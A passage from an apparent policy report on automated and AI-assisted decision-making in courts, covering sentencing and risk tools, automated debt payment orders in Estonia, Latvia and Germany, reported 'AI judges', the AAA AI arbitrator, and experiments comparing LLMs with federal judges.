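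Wu and Lin found in data from Shanghai's prosecution service that cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentences that prosecutors proposed with the software's help and 65.6 per cent of those proposed without it.

Cases weren't assigned to the software at random, so the ten-point difference could mean that the software improves the proposals, or that prosecutors used it more for routine offences, where judges rarely object anyway. The judge may also see a recommendation from the same system, much as Shenzhen's trial and appeal judges share a system, so agreement between judge and prosecutor doesn't show that they weighed the case separately.

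In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the software's number first had a very hard time moving away from it, even when the facts called for something else. Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before consulting the system.

The High People's Court of Jiangsu province uses software to check sentences after judges have chosen them. The software predicts a sentence from the case file and issues a warning if the judge's sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold. For example, if the software predicts 24 months and the judge chooses 15, the gap is 37.5 per cent of the prediction, which would trigger a warning if the threshold were 30 per cent.

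This reverses prior review, because the software now checks the judge. It should reduce the influence of seeing a number first, provided that the judge actually decides first. But it adds pressure to conform afterwards, especially if a supervisor can see the warnings. A judge who expects a warning may choose 18 months instead, which is 25 per cent below the prediction and triggers none. The records would then show few warnings and a high rate of agreement, even though the software had changed the sentence. If later versions are trained on those sentences, the range that counts as normal will shrink.

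In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports an even stronger claim from the Supreme People's Court's information centre, that the national system alters perceived human errors in verdicts. Chen doesn't make clear whether these errors are only wrong dates and article numbers or also include unusual sentences.

In February 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo, began piloting a tool that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. Its training data covered only 2014 to 2019, and the developers removed race from the variables. According to press reports, judges followed the recommendation in about a third of cases. It is hard to tell how independently they decided the rest without knowing how far their sentences differed from the recommendations. A magistrate who raised a recommended ten months to eleven would count as departing,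 but may still have used the recommendation as a starting point.

### What a defendant can contest

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the rating when refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

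Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders instead of him, and that it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It said he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, that gender made the predictions more accurate, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

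However, the court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required the report containing the score to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether such tools overstate minority offenders' risk. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

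These limits are weaker than they look. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and a defendant has practically no way to disprove that. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much to discount a particular score. Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that a recommendation can change a judge's decisions even when it adds no new information, and giving independent reasons wouldn't prevent this.

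A defendant with a PSA score is better off in one respect, because the formula is public. The man accused of taking the bicycle, or his lawyer, could recalculate his score and, if the missed hearing belonged to someone else, show that his 5 should be a 4. He would have more trouble contesting the local table, because it is a policy that applies to everyone. A 2019 Idaho law goes further by opening the records behind pretrial risk tools to the public and barring their makers from claiming trade secrets against a defendant.

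Timing can make these rights hard to use. Utah's judges made the first decision without hearing from anyone, so a mistake in the record could only come up at a later hearing. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the hearing. Hearings usually took under five minutes, and public defenders said little. Defendants in Shanghai are much worse off. Wu and Lin report that defence lawyers there have no access to the 206 system, can't challenge its algorithms and often don't know that the prosecutor used it.

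### Which tools are still in use

Court systems rarely seem to withdraw these tools because of test results. Without waiting for any results, Dane County announced that it would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final report came four years after that date and found no benefit, yet commissioners may still use the scores, though they don't have to follow them (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*). The county may have kept the tool because it is cheap and did no measurable harm.

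The mid-Atlantic city stopped using its tool in March 2020 because the pandemic had ended the in-person interviews the tool needed. Angelova and colleagues describe the pause as temporary. The bigger setbacks were political. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that had promoted risk scores for years, withdrew its support over concerns about racial bias. That November, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with a system based on risk assessment.

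Other places have kept their risk tools or added new ones. Reforms that cut the use of jail in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, included a risk tool, according to the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026). They also included programmes that send people to treatment instead of jail, so the tool's own effect is unknown. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists the states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing, including Alabama, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon. Colorado uses one for sex offenders.

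China's tools have mostly spread. The 206 system is in its fourth version, and provinces including Anhui, Shanxi, Guizhou and Henan have adopted similar systems from iFlyTek. Wu and Lin write that Shanghai expects to use its own system in every criminal case. Neither they nor the Oxford Institute reports an experiment like Dane County's, in which some judges decide without the software.

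## Issuing orders in undisputed cases without a judge

In criminal courts that use scoring and sentencing programs, judges issue the orders, even where they usually follow the program's recommendations. In undisputed debt cases, some European countries let much simpler software issue the order.

### From an online form to the bailiff

In Estonia, the order for payment follows the rules in Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure* (2005) (Riigi Teataja is the state gazette). If the plumber lived there, his 2,000-euro claim for the boiler would go like this:

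1. The plumber fills in an online form with the sum, a short account of the debt and a short description of the evidence he could produce later. He doesn't attach any evidence. He confirms that the bill is due and that he has done the work, and acknowledges that lying to the court can be a crime.

2. Within ten working days, the court decides whether the claim qualifies. It must be for a fixed sum of up to 8,000 euros, including interest and penalties, and these extras can't exceed the main debt. Claims against bankrupt people don't qualify.

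3. The court sends the customer a proposal for payment and a blank objection form. The proposal must explain that the court hasn't fully checked the claim.

4. The customer has 15 days from receiving the proposal to pay or object, or 30 days if it reaches them abroad. An objection needs no reasons. It moves the case into ordinary proceedings, unless the plumber has asked to drop the matter if the customer objects.

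5. If the customer does neither, the court issues the order for payment. The plumber can take it to a bailiff immediately, even if the customer hasn't received the order yet.

Deciding without evidence is sensible for many debts. Many people don't pay because they have no money, and a hearing would only add to what they owe. In this procedure the only costs the debtor repays are the court fee and a flat 20 euros towards the creditor's costs. But silence doesn't always mean the debtor agrees. They may have misunderstood the letter or taken it for a scam, and the court can't tell these people from the ones who simply owe the money.

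### The conditions software can check

Since 31 May 2014, § 489² of the code has allowed the court's information system to issue the proposal, the order for payment or any other order in this procedure. The system must automatically check that the prerequisites are met, and nobody has to sign what it issues.

In the plumber's case, this rule-based software could compare 2,000 euros with the 8,000-euro limit, look up whether the customer is bankrupt and count the days since the proposal arrived. It couldn't check whether the plumber fitted the boiler properly, because its only information about that is his own confirmation.

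The assistant judges whom the software replaces don't check this either. *Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure* (Kalamees and Sein, 2020) explains that these court officials, who lack a judge's power to apply the law, normally handle such claims. They check that the form contains the required information and presume that it is true. The online form already blocks claims with blank fields. Assistant judges should pass legally difficult cases to a judge, but rarely do.

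So automating an order removes less human judgment than it might seem to, but it does remove the chance that a person will notice something odd, such as a rental company claiming the same round sum from forty customers.

### The "robot judge"

In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" to decide small claims of less than 7,000 euros, with appeals going to a human judge. Other outlets repeated the story for years. In 2022 the ministry denied that such a project had ever existed.

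When the article appeared, Estonian law had allowed automated orders for almost five years, but only for claims that nobody had contested. Under § 489², the case goes to a human judge as soon as the customer disagrees, whereas a robot judge would have had to decide whether to believe the plumber or the customer.

The story probably grew out of a real discussion. Kalamees and Sein report a proposal from the same year to hand the whole order-for-payment procedure, which was seen as just a "post office duty", to computer systems, including AI. They opposed the idea because EU law was moving towards closer checks on these claims.

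### What happened to 33,934 claims

Luha, an analyst at Estonia's justice ministry, reports in the courts' yearbook that the courts dealt with 33,934 debt claims in this procedure in 2025. The shares below are calculated from the yearbook's figures on what became of these claims, and the last column follows from the code.

| Outcome | Claims | Share | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 21,451 | 63.2% | The debtor neither paid nor objected, and the court issued an order |
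| Moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 | 22.1% | The debtor objected, the court couldn't deliver the proposal, or the two sides settled |
| Closed | 4,236 | 12.5% | The debtor paid, or objected after the creditor had asked to stop in that event |
| Dismissed | 750 | 2.2% | The claim didn't qualify or the form was defective |

Fewer than 35 per cent of debtors objected. That figure counts every case in the second and third rows as an objection, but those rows also include people who paid and people whom the court couldn't find.

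The figures don't show how many of the 21,451 people owed the money or how many of the orders came from software, which could be none or all of them. Because § 489² also covers proposals and dismissals, software may have had a part in all 33,934 cases.

Other sources don't show what share of orders the system issues automatically. Kalamees and Sein wrote six years after the amendment that assistant judges resolved the claims, although software did much of the checking. IDEAL, a European project on enforcing judgments across borders, lists a judge, an assistant judge and the information system as possible issuers but doesn't say how many orders each issues. The system records every operation in every case, so the ministry could presumably count the unsigned orders. Without that count, Estonia clearly permits automated orders but only probably uses them routinely.

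In October 2025 a lawyer at Latvia's justice ministry emailed the Estonian ministry with similar questions (Rieksta-Liepiņa, 2025, *EOPP and the Estonian Code of Civil Procedure*). Latvia was planning its own system-generated decisions, and wanted a sample order and details of any cases in which the Estonian system had produced a wrong one. One worry was what to do about a typing error in a decision that no person had made.

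Automation mainly saves staff time and can't shorten these cases much. The average debt claim took 60 days. The debtor can use up to 15 of those, and some of the rest is presumably spent finding the debtor.

Parents can use the same procedure to claim child maintenance. Here an objection must give reasons, and a parent who says they cannot afford to pay must send evidence of their income and property. In 2025 the courts granted 397 of the 932 maintenance claims (43 per cent) and moved 344 (37 per cent) to ordinary proceedings. A larger share of these cases went to a judge, even though objecting is harder. One possible reason is that a parent knows who sent the claim and what it is about, while someone whose old phone debt now belongs to a collection agency may not.

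### Latvia's fully automatic procedure

Latvia's reform is easier to classify because it covers every new claim of this kind. Parliament passed it on 21 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to the parliament's press release, *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (Saeima, 2026), courts can now decide simple debt cases without a judge assessing each one. The procedure applies to debts of up to 15,000 euros that the creditor can document, for example with a contract or an invoice, but not to debts that several people owe jointly.

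In Latvia, a creditor files a claim online and pays the fee in the same system, according to the Court Administration's notice *Par automatizācijas procesu saistību piespiedu izpildīšanu brīdinājuma kārtībā* (2026). The system looks up the debtor's address from the name and personal code. It does not accept the claim if the debtor has died, has limited legal capacity or has no registered address, or if a debtor company no longer exists.

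The debtor then receives a warning and has 30 days to choose one of four answers:

- A: they admit the whole debt.
- B: they don't admit it.
- C: they have already paid, in which case they must attach proof.
- D: they admit part of the debt and state how much.

The software generates the decision from the answer and certifies it with an electronic seal. The law firm BDO's *Legislation Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the decision binds the parties without a judge's signature.

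Some people could choose wrongly between B and C. Someone who paid the plumber in cash and lost the receipt can't prove payment, so they should choose B rather than C. But they may not think of having paid as denying the debt. The form could avoid this by including an instruction to choose B for people who paid but have no receipt.

Debtors need one of the state's electronic signature tools to answer through the portal. They can still answer by email, by post or in person, which matters most for older and poorer debtors.

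The justice ministry, which drafted the bill, argues that little changes for the parties, because judges already decided these claims by criteria in the law and automation covers only cases in which the debtor admits the debt or has had a chance to dispute it. The reform also raised the time for objections from 14 days to 30. It expressly lets the court correct errors in automated decisions, on its own initiative or at a party's request, which answers the worry in Rieksta-Liepiņa's email. Estonia's rules on the order for payment contain no such specific provision on corrections, although its general rules on correcting court orders presumably apply.

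The ministry also expects judges to have more time for complex civil cases, but nobody seems to have published results yet.

### Germany and Bulgaria

Germany has worked this way for much longer, as some of its courts began to process payment orders by machine in the 1980s. The German procedure now runs automatically in most cases, and Austria's is also heavily automated, according to *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025), a study for Estonia's justice ministry. Under the German code of civil procedure, a machine-processed order carries the court's seal and needs no signature.

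The German procedure has two stages. The court first sends the customer a payment order, without checking whether the plumber is entitled to the money. If the customer doesn't object within two weeks, the plumber can apply for an enforcement order, and the customer gets another two weeks to object to that. The customer doesn't have to give reasons for objecting at either stage. A customer who missed the first letter can therefore still object to the enforcement order.

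Germany also bars lenders from using the procedure for consumer loans whose annual rate is more than 12 percentage points above a reference rate that the central bank publishes. Software can easily check this limit because it is a single number.

Bulgaria has automated less. Mondaq's *Reform of Enforcement and Order for Payment Proceedings* reports that new rules took effect on 1 July 2025, a year later than planned. They introduced new forms and require some applicants to file electronically, which automates the paperwork around the order. Judges must refuse an order against a consumer if the claim rests, or probably rests, on an unfair contract term, and a program that only checks a form can't make that decision.

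### If the order is wrong

In all these countries, a debtor's best chance is to object before the order becomes enforceable, because objecting takes almost no effort and brings in a human judge. Their options after that vary much more between countries.

| | Estonia | Latvia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 15 days | 30 days | Two weeks, but a later objection counts until the court issues the enforcement order |
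| Reasons for objecting | None | None, but proof if the debtor claims to have paid | None |
| After the enforceable order | Appeal within 15 days on narrow grounds | Correction of errors by the court | Another objection within two weeks, without reasons |

In Estonia, an appeal succeeds only in a few situations. If the court didn't deliver the proposal in person or electronically, the debtor can show that it arrived late through no fault of their own. They can also show that a good reason beyond their control, such as a serious illness, kept them from objecting. Otherwise, they can argue that the claim never qualified for the procedure, that the court seriously broke its rules or that the claim is evidently unjustified. The circuit court's decision can't be appealed to the Supreme Court.

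The plumber's customer would probably lose such an appeal if they had simply forgotten the deadline. Photographs of a leak show that the plumber's claim can be disputed, but they hardly make it evidently unjustified. In Germany, the same customer could get a hearing by objecting to the enforcement order in one sentence.

Latvian law has also let debtors contest an order afterwards by suing the creditor within a limited time, and neither Saeima nor BDO mentions a change to this. Suing is a much bigger step than ticking a box, and the power to correct errors is probably better suited to a wrong sum or name than to a dispute about the boiler.

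Debtors can respond by the deadline only if they know about the claim. According to IDEAL, a document in Estonia's online court system legally counts as received when the recipient opens or acknowledges it. The rule is stricter in Latvia, where the Supreme Court's *Increase in security deposit for an ancillary complaint in civil cases* describes an earlier amendment under which sending the warning to a debtor's official electronic address is enough. A Latvian debtor who never checks that mailbox could let all 30 days pass without knowing about the warning.

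### A speeding penalty in the small print

Kalamees and Sein invented a case to show what a purely formal check misses. Paul rents a Tesla for four days at 199 euros a day, or 796 euros. Under the company's standard contract, a customer who exceeds the speed limit by more than 40 km/h owes a penalty of 100 euros, plus 10 euros for every km/h over the limit. Paul drives at 111 km/h where the limit is 70, and the car records it. The company wants another 510 euros, for a total of 1,306.

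The claim passes every test on the form because it is below the limit, it comes from a contract, and the penalty is smaller than the rent. But the penalty clause is probably invalid, because the penalty is out of proportion to any harm the company suffered. In an ordinary lawsuit, the judge would have to consider this even if Paul never mentioned it, and would refuse the 510 euros. In the fast procedure, Paul owes all 1,306 euros if he doesn't object.

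This conflicts with an EU directive of 1993 under which unfair terms in consumer contracts don't bind the consumer. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled several times on how the directive applies to orders for payment. In 2012, in a Spanish case, the Court held that a judge who has the contract must be able to reject an unfair term without waiting for an objection. Otherwise a business could avoid the directive by choosing the fast procedure. In 2016 it added that if the official who issues the order can't examine the contract, the court that enforces the order must be able to.

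The Court accepted in 2018 that a country may rely on the consumer to object, but only if objecting is easy. Poland's rules failed because consumers had only two weeks to object, had to give reasons and evidence, and had to pay three quarters of the court fee. Slovakia's rules also failed because consumers had only 15 days and had to give reasons. In 2019 the Court held that a judge with serious doubts about a term must be able to ask for the contract.

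Estonia is in between, because it gives the debtor 15 days but requires no reasons. In 2020 Kalamees and Sein thought this was probably good enough where nothing on the form looked unfair. By 2025, writing with Saare, they had concluded it wasn't. Debtors often don't know how much depends on an objection. The objection form also has a box for reasons, which might make people think they need a legal argument within 15 days. The bailiff can't examine the contract either, so no one does at any stage.

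They suggest redesigning the form, which would cost very little. They also suggest giving consumers considerably longer to object, though they note that the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on how long is enough. Latvia's 30 days are a step in that direction. Their more demanding remedy is to treat every consumer claim as legally difficult, so that assistant judges pass it to a judge, who asks for the contract. That would restore review before an order is issued and largely end automated orders against consumers.

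In a Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held that a heavy workload doesn't excuse a court from checking a contract for unfair terms. It also requires courts to state in their decisions whether they have done so, and to warn the consumer that they can't raise the point after the deadline. Software could print the warning on every order, but it couldn't truthfully state that a court had checked the contract.

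Having judges review the contracts may be more manageable than it sounds. In 2024 Estonia's courts received 46,429 debt claims in the fast procedure, and 48 per cent of them, about 22,300, came from consumer credit, according to Luha. At 15 minutes per contract, the reviews would take about 5,600 hours. The courts assume that a judge has 1,600 hours a year for cases, so this would require three or four full-time judges. At an hour per contract it would require about 14, which is a lot for a small country. Receiving the contracts in a standard format would help keep the time per claim low.

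### Why Estonia's courts stopped taking consumer loans

EU law requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay. In November 2023 Estonia's Supreme Court ruled that lenders must prove they did this even in the fast procedure for undisputed claims, and that courts must check it without being asked. A lender that didn't make the assessment can't collect the agreed interest. But the online form doesn't require this proof, so the courts had no way to do the check within the procedure.

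Judges eventually agreed with the courts' payment order department to pause processing these claims. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* quotes Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, the country's largest. Härmand thought lenders were giving loans to people who should never have got them, and by approving the claims "we're just creating more debtors".

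Better software wouldn't easily have solved this. According to ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, Maris Juha, a judge at the same court, described small lenders who defend their loans by saying that the monthly payments are less than half of the borrower's income. A program could apply that rule, but Juha considers it inadequate because the lender has to make sure that the borrower can keep up the payments for the whole term. That depends on rent, children and other debts. A person with a dozen loans might pass the test for each loan.

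As a result, applications for orders for payment fell by 34 per cent, from 47,380 in 2024 to 31,120 in 2025. The courts dealt with 58 per cent fewer consumer credit claims in this way than in 2023. The number didn't fall to zero, perhaps because the suspension began partway through the year.

Most of the missing claims don't seem to have come back as ordinary lawsuits, at least in 2025. The courts received about 16,300 fewer applications in the fast procedure but only 2,300 more ordinary civil cases. The comparison is rough, because fewer payment orders also means fewer cases moving on to ordinary proceedings, and that drop masks some new lawsuits in the total. Lenders may have been waiting for new rules, settling with borrowers or giving up on small debts. The reason matters a great deal to borrowers, since late interest may keep growing while a lender waits.

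Argo Virkebau, who runs the group that owns the collection agency Julius Inkasso, objected that a lawsuit costs the debtor about 20 times as much as an order for payment. That seems high for small claims. On Paul's 1,306 euros, the 2020 court fee was 45 euros for an order for payment and 200 for a lawsuit. With the flat 20 euros for costs, the order would have cost him 65 euros. A lawsuit would have cost 20 times that only if his opponent's lawyer had charged about 1,100 euros, nearly as much as the claim. Still, the objection has some basis, because a borrower who owes the full amount does pay more if the claim goes through a lawsuit.

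The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, wants the reformed procedure to prevent lenders from collecting loans they gave improperly. The government is also preparing a register of people's existing loans. The register could allow part of the check to happen when someone applies for a loan, and the court's software might later use it for its own checks.

Estonia has also acted against bad data from companies that file claims in bulk through a direct link between computer systems. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *„Maksekäsu kiirmenetluse infosüsteemi asutamine ja infosüsteemi pidamise põhimäärus“ muutmine* (2025), an October regulation, lets the ministry cut off that link for three years if a company submits false or incomplete information. The threat is useful because a system that relies on the creditor's form is only as accurate as the information the creditor provides.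 But someone has to discover the false information first, most likely a debtor who objects.

### Automatic convictions in England

England has planned something similar for minor crimes. The 2017 plan for automatic online convictions fell with its bill, but the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 revived it. The Act would let software convict and fine a defendant without a magistrate, but only for minor offences that don't carry a prison sentence and that ministers have listed in regulations. The government named three to begin with: travelling by train without a ticket, travelling by tram without a ticket and fishing with an unlicensed rod.

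The defendant must be an adult, plead guilty online and actively agree to an automatic conviction. Everyone else goes before a magistrate as usual. The fine is a standard amount. A magistrates' court can later set aside a conviction that seems unjust, or replace an unjust fine.

This protects people better than an order for payment in one way, because a passenger who ignores the letter can't be convicted automatically. The main danger is that people plead guilty to get it over with. A passenger whose phone died with the ticket on it may have a good argument, but no one will tell them so if they click through the form quickly. A standard fine is also harder on people with low incomes, whereas magistrates normally adjust fines to income.

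The provision can't take effect until ministers make regulations, and they don't appear to have made any. It therefore still counts as announced, more than four years after Parliament passed it.

A human procedure for the same sort of case has failed badly. In England, magistrates decide many minor prosecutions alone and on paper. In August 2024 the chief magistrate ruled that train companies had used this procedure for fare offences it didn't cover, which made about 74,000 convictions void. A magistrate had dealt with each of those cases, and even very simple software is good at checking whether an offence is on the permitted list. If the list had been wrong, though, the software would have made the same mistake in every case.

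## Deciding disputed cases

In the payment procedures of Estonia, Latvia and Germany, a person takes over the case from the software if a party objects. No court appears to let software decide a disputed case. The American survey and the Pakistani chat logs suggest that some judges may ask a chatbot who should win, but the judge still signs the judgment. Most stories about AI judges describe software that drafts judgments for a judge or handles uncontested cases.

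### Courts reported to have AI judges

The oldest of these accounts concerns China's internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, which hold online hearings in disputes over internet shopping, internet loans and copyright. In 2019 foreign journalists watched a Hangzhou hearing at which an avatar in a black robe asked a party whether they objected to the evidence. The avatar asked standard questions, while a human judge followed the hearing and made the rulings. *Robot Judge* (2025), a note from the Baltic law firm Ellex, describes AI systems that generate judgments in these courts under human oversight.

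Under Chinese law, the losing party can normally appeal to a higher court within 15 days. But in simple small claims the first judgment is final and a party can only ask for a retrial, so the judge's check of the draft is almost the only protection against a mistake by the software.

The most recent news is from Abu Dhabi, where the judicial department announced a platform in July 2026 to support decisions "under full human supervision and validation", according to Aletihad. Gagadget (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, however, wrote that AI would start issuing court judgments there. The first phase began operating in late September, and the department expects to finish the platform over 18 months, according to Emarat Al Youm (2026).

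The first tool, the Judicial Assistant, serves prosecutors and criminal courts. Aletihad's Arabic edition (2026) reports that the tool analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment with citations to statutes and earlier rulings. The recommendation doesn't bind the judge, who makes the final decision, and a convicted defendant can appeal through the ordinary criminal process.

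Abu Dhabi has therefore started with criminal cases, which supporters of the stepwise thesis would leave until late. The prosecutor and the judge may also be reading recommendations from the same software, as with Shanghai's 206 system. The United Arab Emirates had no law on AI in criminal proceedings as of March 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, so the judge's final say rests on general criminal procedure and policy.

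Other Emirati projects are further from an AI judge than their publicity suggests. Gulf News' *No papers, no documents, no lawyers* describes the federal justice ministry's "court of the future", whose platform suggests a draft judgment that the judge can edit or replace. Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi also plans systems that process enforcement requests automatically and lift restrictions on debtors once they have paid. Those systems could end up issuing automated orders, and people would need a way to object to them because they do dispute whether a payment arrived, as the South African car case showed.

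Kazakhstan has the largest number of automated cases. Its courts used automation to process 665,000 of two million cases and other matters in 2024, according to Orda.kz's *Supreme Court Chair Meets with President Toqayev*. In *Digital transformation of the judicial system*, the chair, Aslambek Mergaliyev, describes how the software handles a bailiff's request to stop a debtor from leaving the country. It checks whether the debt is above a fixed threshold and whether the debtor had proper notice. It then drafts the order within a minute, and a judge signs it.

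The software also drafts child support orders. Since August 2024 it has drafted rulings on traffic accidents from police records when nobody contests the evidence. In all these procedures, either the law leaves the judge little to decide or the parties agree on the facts, so the 665,000 figure isn't evidence that software decides disputes. A debtor or driver can still challenge the signed order in court, as before.

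In disputed cases, Kazakhstan's judges have an AI assistant that organises the claim, finds similar cases and predicts the outcome. Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* quotes a court official who reports many more settlements since the assistant was introduced, and Mergaliyev writes that over 56 per cent of disputes in the capital's court now end in conciliation. Neither source gives a comparison group. If a conciliation judge shares the prediction with a claimant who then settles for less because of it, the software has influenced the case and there is no judgment to appeal.

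In December 2026 Yevgeny Bolgert, a member of parliament, also said that the software drafts standard decisions in the most repetitive cases and that the judge proofreads, decides and signs. Basenova (2026) reported his remarks under the headline "AI instead of judges". Kazakhstan's new Digital Code defines a "fully automated decision" as one in which no person weighs the circumstances or confirms the result, according to Mondaq's *The year of digitalisation and AI in Kazakhstan*. The code allows such decisions only where the law permits them, and the courts' own rules provide for drafts.

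In September 2026, the chair of Russia's Supreme Court approved a plan with a target for AI to prepare 30 to 50 per cent of draft procedural documents by 2030. Higher courts are also expected to overturn 15 to 30 per cent fewer decisions under the plan, according to *К 2030 году в России ИИ будет готовить до половины судебных документов* (Novikov, 2026).

### The AI arbitrator

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs arbitrations, opened what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only on documents. It developed the system with the consulting firm McKinsey, using more than 1,500 past construction awards. A case goes like this:

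1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims, replies and documents.

2. The software summarises each side's position, and the parties can correct the summary.

3. It assesses the claims, recommends an outcome with reasons and drafts an award.

4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

The name overstates the software's role, because nothing binds the parties until a person decides. Still, the software works through the whole dispute, from reading the evidence to proposing a winner, and few courts use software for all of that. The second step resembles the practice in Singapore's small claims tribunals, where the parties also see the summaries.

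If the arbitrator misses a mistake, the loser has little recourse. American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but not for an ordinary error of fact or law. The arbitrator's check therefore matters more than a trial judge's, because a party can usually appeal a judge's mistake.

Both sides must consent, which will limit the number of cases. A contractor waiting for payment has good reason to want a quick decision, but the client who owes the money often benefits from delay. The parties are more likely to agree in the original contract, before they know who will owe whom. Arbitration is also private, so outsiders depend on the AAA to publish how many cases the system has handled and how often arbitrators change its recommendation.

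The AAA's system partly supports Volokh's prediction that arbitration would try AI deciders before the courts did, although it still has a human decision-maker.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada planned a similar tool for unemployment benefit appeals, which depend on testimony. Someone refused benefits can appeal to a referee, a state official who holds a hearing. In many cases, the two sides disagree about the facts. For example, an employer may testify that a worker stopped turning up, while the worker testifies that she phoned in sick.

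In 2024 the state's employment department contracted with Google for a system that reads the hearing transcript and the documents, compares them with state law and earlier rulings, and drafts a decision. The referee reviews the draft and issues the ruling. This report classifies the tool as announced, based on the contract alone.

Advocates for claimants objected that the tool could save much time only if referees checked its work superficially. A rough estimate suggests that careful checking could also save a lot of time. An hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words, which take some 40 minutes to read. With another 20 minutes for the documents and the draft, a careful check would take about an hour. If a referee needs three hours to write a ruling unaided, the tool would still save two hours. But a five-minute skim would save nearly three, and a department with a backlog might reward referees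 who skim.

A mistake would be hard to correct later. The worker can appeal to a board of review and then to a state court, but the court has to accept the board's findings of fact if evidence supports them. Suppose the software overlooked the worker's testimony, and its draft found that she never phoned. The employer's testimony supports that finding, so the court would probably accept it.

### The same case for judges and a model

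The best evidence on whether LLMs could decide disputes comes from experiments that gave a model the same case papers as human judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an LLM to repeat an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. The defendant was a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The question was whether the court could convict him without proof that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

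Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's attitude. The precedent supported the conviction in half the versions and supported overturning it in the rest. The defendant was either remorseful and active in reconciliation, or unrepentant and contemptuous of the court. His later attitude had no bearing on the legal question, so a judge who followed the law strictly would ignore it.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The full trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for the model, so they gave it summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows the share who upheld the conviction, calculated from the paper's figures, and includes 91 law students who had done the same experiment.

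| Who decided | Precedent supported the conviction | Precedent supported overturning it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 judges | 65% | 86% |
| 91 students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs | 98% | 76% |

The judges' decisions moved in the opposite direction from the precedent, though with so few judges this may be chance. The defendant's attitude also swayed them. They upheld the conviction 93 per cent of the time if he was unrepentant and 56 per cent if he was remorseful. GPT-4o showed no such preference and followed precedent better than the judges did, but it still upheld the conviction in three quarters of the runs in which the precedent favoured overturning it.

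Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o still treated the defendant's remorse as irrelevant. In 12 of 14 further tests with other models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

A second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), avoids some of the weaknesses of the first. It used an ordinary car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judge only had to choose which state's law applied.

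Depending on the version, the judge sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. GPT-5 received the full materials at once and decided each version 25 times.

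GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. With only 61 judges, the true rate for judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 65 per cent. All 200 runs used the same dispute, so they don't show how often GPT-5 would go wrong on others.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also got every run right, and the older GPT-4o scored 90 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent, about the same as the judges, but for a different reason. It applied the law of the friends' home state every time, which is always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. It would therefore have scored 100 per cent on a test that used only South Dakota cases.

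### Whether following the law more closely makes a better judge

Many of the judges' errors were failures to apply the Kansas cap. The law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent. They were more likely to avoid it under South Dakota's vaguer test than under Wyoming's fixed rule. They probably thought the cap was unfair to a badly injured woman, but this is an inference from the results, because their opinions usually didn't mention the cap.

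The argument for the model is that Parker's damages shouldn't vary by half a million dollars depending on which judge she gets. Avoiding the cap would also have left the driver to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself. And if a legislature has decided to limit damages, a judge who chooses the other state's law to avoid the limit, without saying so, overrides that decision.

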